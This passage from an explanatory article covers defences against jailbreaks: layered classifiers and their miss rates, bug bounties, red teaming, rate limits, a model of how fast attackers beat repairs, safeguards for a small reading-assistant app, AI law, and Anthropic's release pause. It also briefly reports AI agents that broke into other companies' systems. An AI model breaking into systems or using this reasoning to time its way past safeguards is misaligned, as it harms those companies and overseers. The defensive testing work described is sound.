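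Multiplying the layers' miss rates also assumes that each layer can block an attack by itself. In Anthropic's production design, an attack that gets past the probe never reaches the second classifier. If each stage of such a system independently missed 5% of attacks, the pair would miss 9.75%. The developer therefore has to make the first stage very sensitive and accept that it will send many harmless exchanges to the second.

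### From one measure to the next

A bounty report is more useful if the company keeps using it. When engineers retrain a classifier on variants of the reported jailbreak, they can leave a few out of training and use them as a regression test for every later version. A classifier's score on examples it was trained on doesn't show much about how it will handle new attacks. For the same reason, Clymer and colleagues don't let the developer train on its testers' attacks, except through the routine repairs that real attackers would also face.

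Testing the repair process is harder, because testers may find only one or two jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variants of each jailbreak and giving them to different testers, to see how long each variant keeps working as the developer patches the product.

Red teaming provides the safety case's estimate of how long it takes to evade the safeguards, and the company can check its logs to see whether real attackers are getting through faster than the testers did. Rate limits determine how long the company has to respond. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, which takes an average of *W* days under the rate limit, and the company takes an average of *R* days to make a repair that would force the attacker to start again. If the success and the repair both arrive at random, the attacker succeeds before the repair with probability R / (W + R).

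| Attempts per day | Average wait for a success | Attacker wins if repair takes 7 days on average | Attacker wins if repair takes 1 day on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 days | 7% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 days | 41% | 9% |
| 5,000, from 50 accounts | 2 days | 78% | 33% |

If nobody reads the logs, nobody fixes the vulnerability and the attacker eventually succeeds in every row of the table, although a strict query limit delays this.

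### A small company on another firm's model

The reading assistant's owner can't retrain the model or inspect the provider's classifiers, but it controls more than it might expect.

| Measure | The owner's part | The provider's part |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Attempts to obtain endings from the finished assistant | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| Red teaming | A few days of attacks on the app, its logins and its data | Exercises with access to unprotected models |
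| Bug bounty | A reporting address, and rewards for flaws in the app | Rewards for universal jailbreaks |
| Limits | Caps per reader on requests, tokens and spending | Caps and bans for the whole company |
| Filters | Checks on the assistant's answers | Trained refusals and built-in classifiers |

The owner's best protection is to control what text the model gets. If a novel is unpublished, the owner can leave out the last chapter, and no jailbreak can extract text the model has never had. The model may have learned the endings of published novels in training, so the owner needs to check its answers. Yang's results suggest using a second model to check each answer, along with a simple rule, such as blocking any answer that names the murderer. The rule will miss paraphrases and block some harmless answers, but it should make its mistakes on different answers than the checking model does.

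Testing ten variants of a request for each of 200 endings would cost about $48 on Claude Fable 5.2, plus the cost of judging the answers. The owner should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model, since a new version may refuse different requests. Attempts to obtain weapons instructions are better left to the provider, which might otherwise mistake the owner's test for an attack and suspend the whole company's access.

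To protect endings, a small firm needs someone who reads the reports and can switch the assistant off, but it doesn't need a full safety case.

### What the law requires

The clearest legal duty to test comes from the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, which has applied since August 2, 2025, to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable and widespread enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Providers must evaluate these models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing, to identify and reduce those risks. The Act's preamble emphasises evaluation before a model first goes on the market, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*. The duty sets no maximum attack success rate, so that rate alone can't determine whether a provider has complied.

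The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the first case, which concerns OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into other companies' systems. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that, as of December 6, the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The case may not settle how much adversarial testing is enough, because it isn't about users jailbreaking a public product.

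Article 55 normally doesn't apply to the reading assistant's owner, because the owner doesn't provide the underlying model. The more general duties in the European Commission's *Article 53* (version of July 27, 2026) also apply to model providers.

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare, although start-ups dispute that exempting smaller companies spares them the burden. Federal testing remains largely voluntary. In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30, he was still proposing mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the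 training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In the same November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had found the classifiers fell short of the standard more capable models require, and that it delayed some launches.

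Some coverage confused this release pause with a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the training delay is meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted it. The six-week minimum doesn't apply to the release pause, which depends on the classifiers.

The pause follows the first rule of Clymer and colleagues' safety case, which is not to release a product whose safeguards leave too much risk. It also fits their formula, in which a more capable model can save an attacker more time or do more damage. Safeguards that were adequate for the previous model may therefore be inadequate for the next one. But the passage that Johnson quotes gives no miss rate or threshold, so outsiders can't tell from it how far the classifiers fell short or what result would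 end the pause.

Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safeguards and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan. It has also given outside evaluators, including the research group METR, "employee-like access" to its models. If that access extends to the classifier tests, these evaluators could check whether the tests justify resuming releases.
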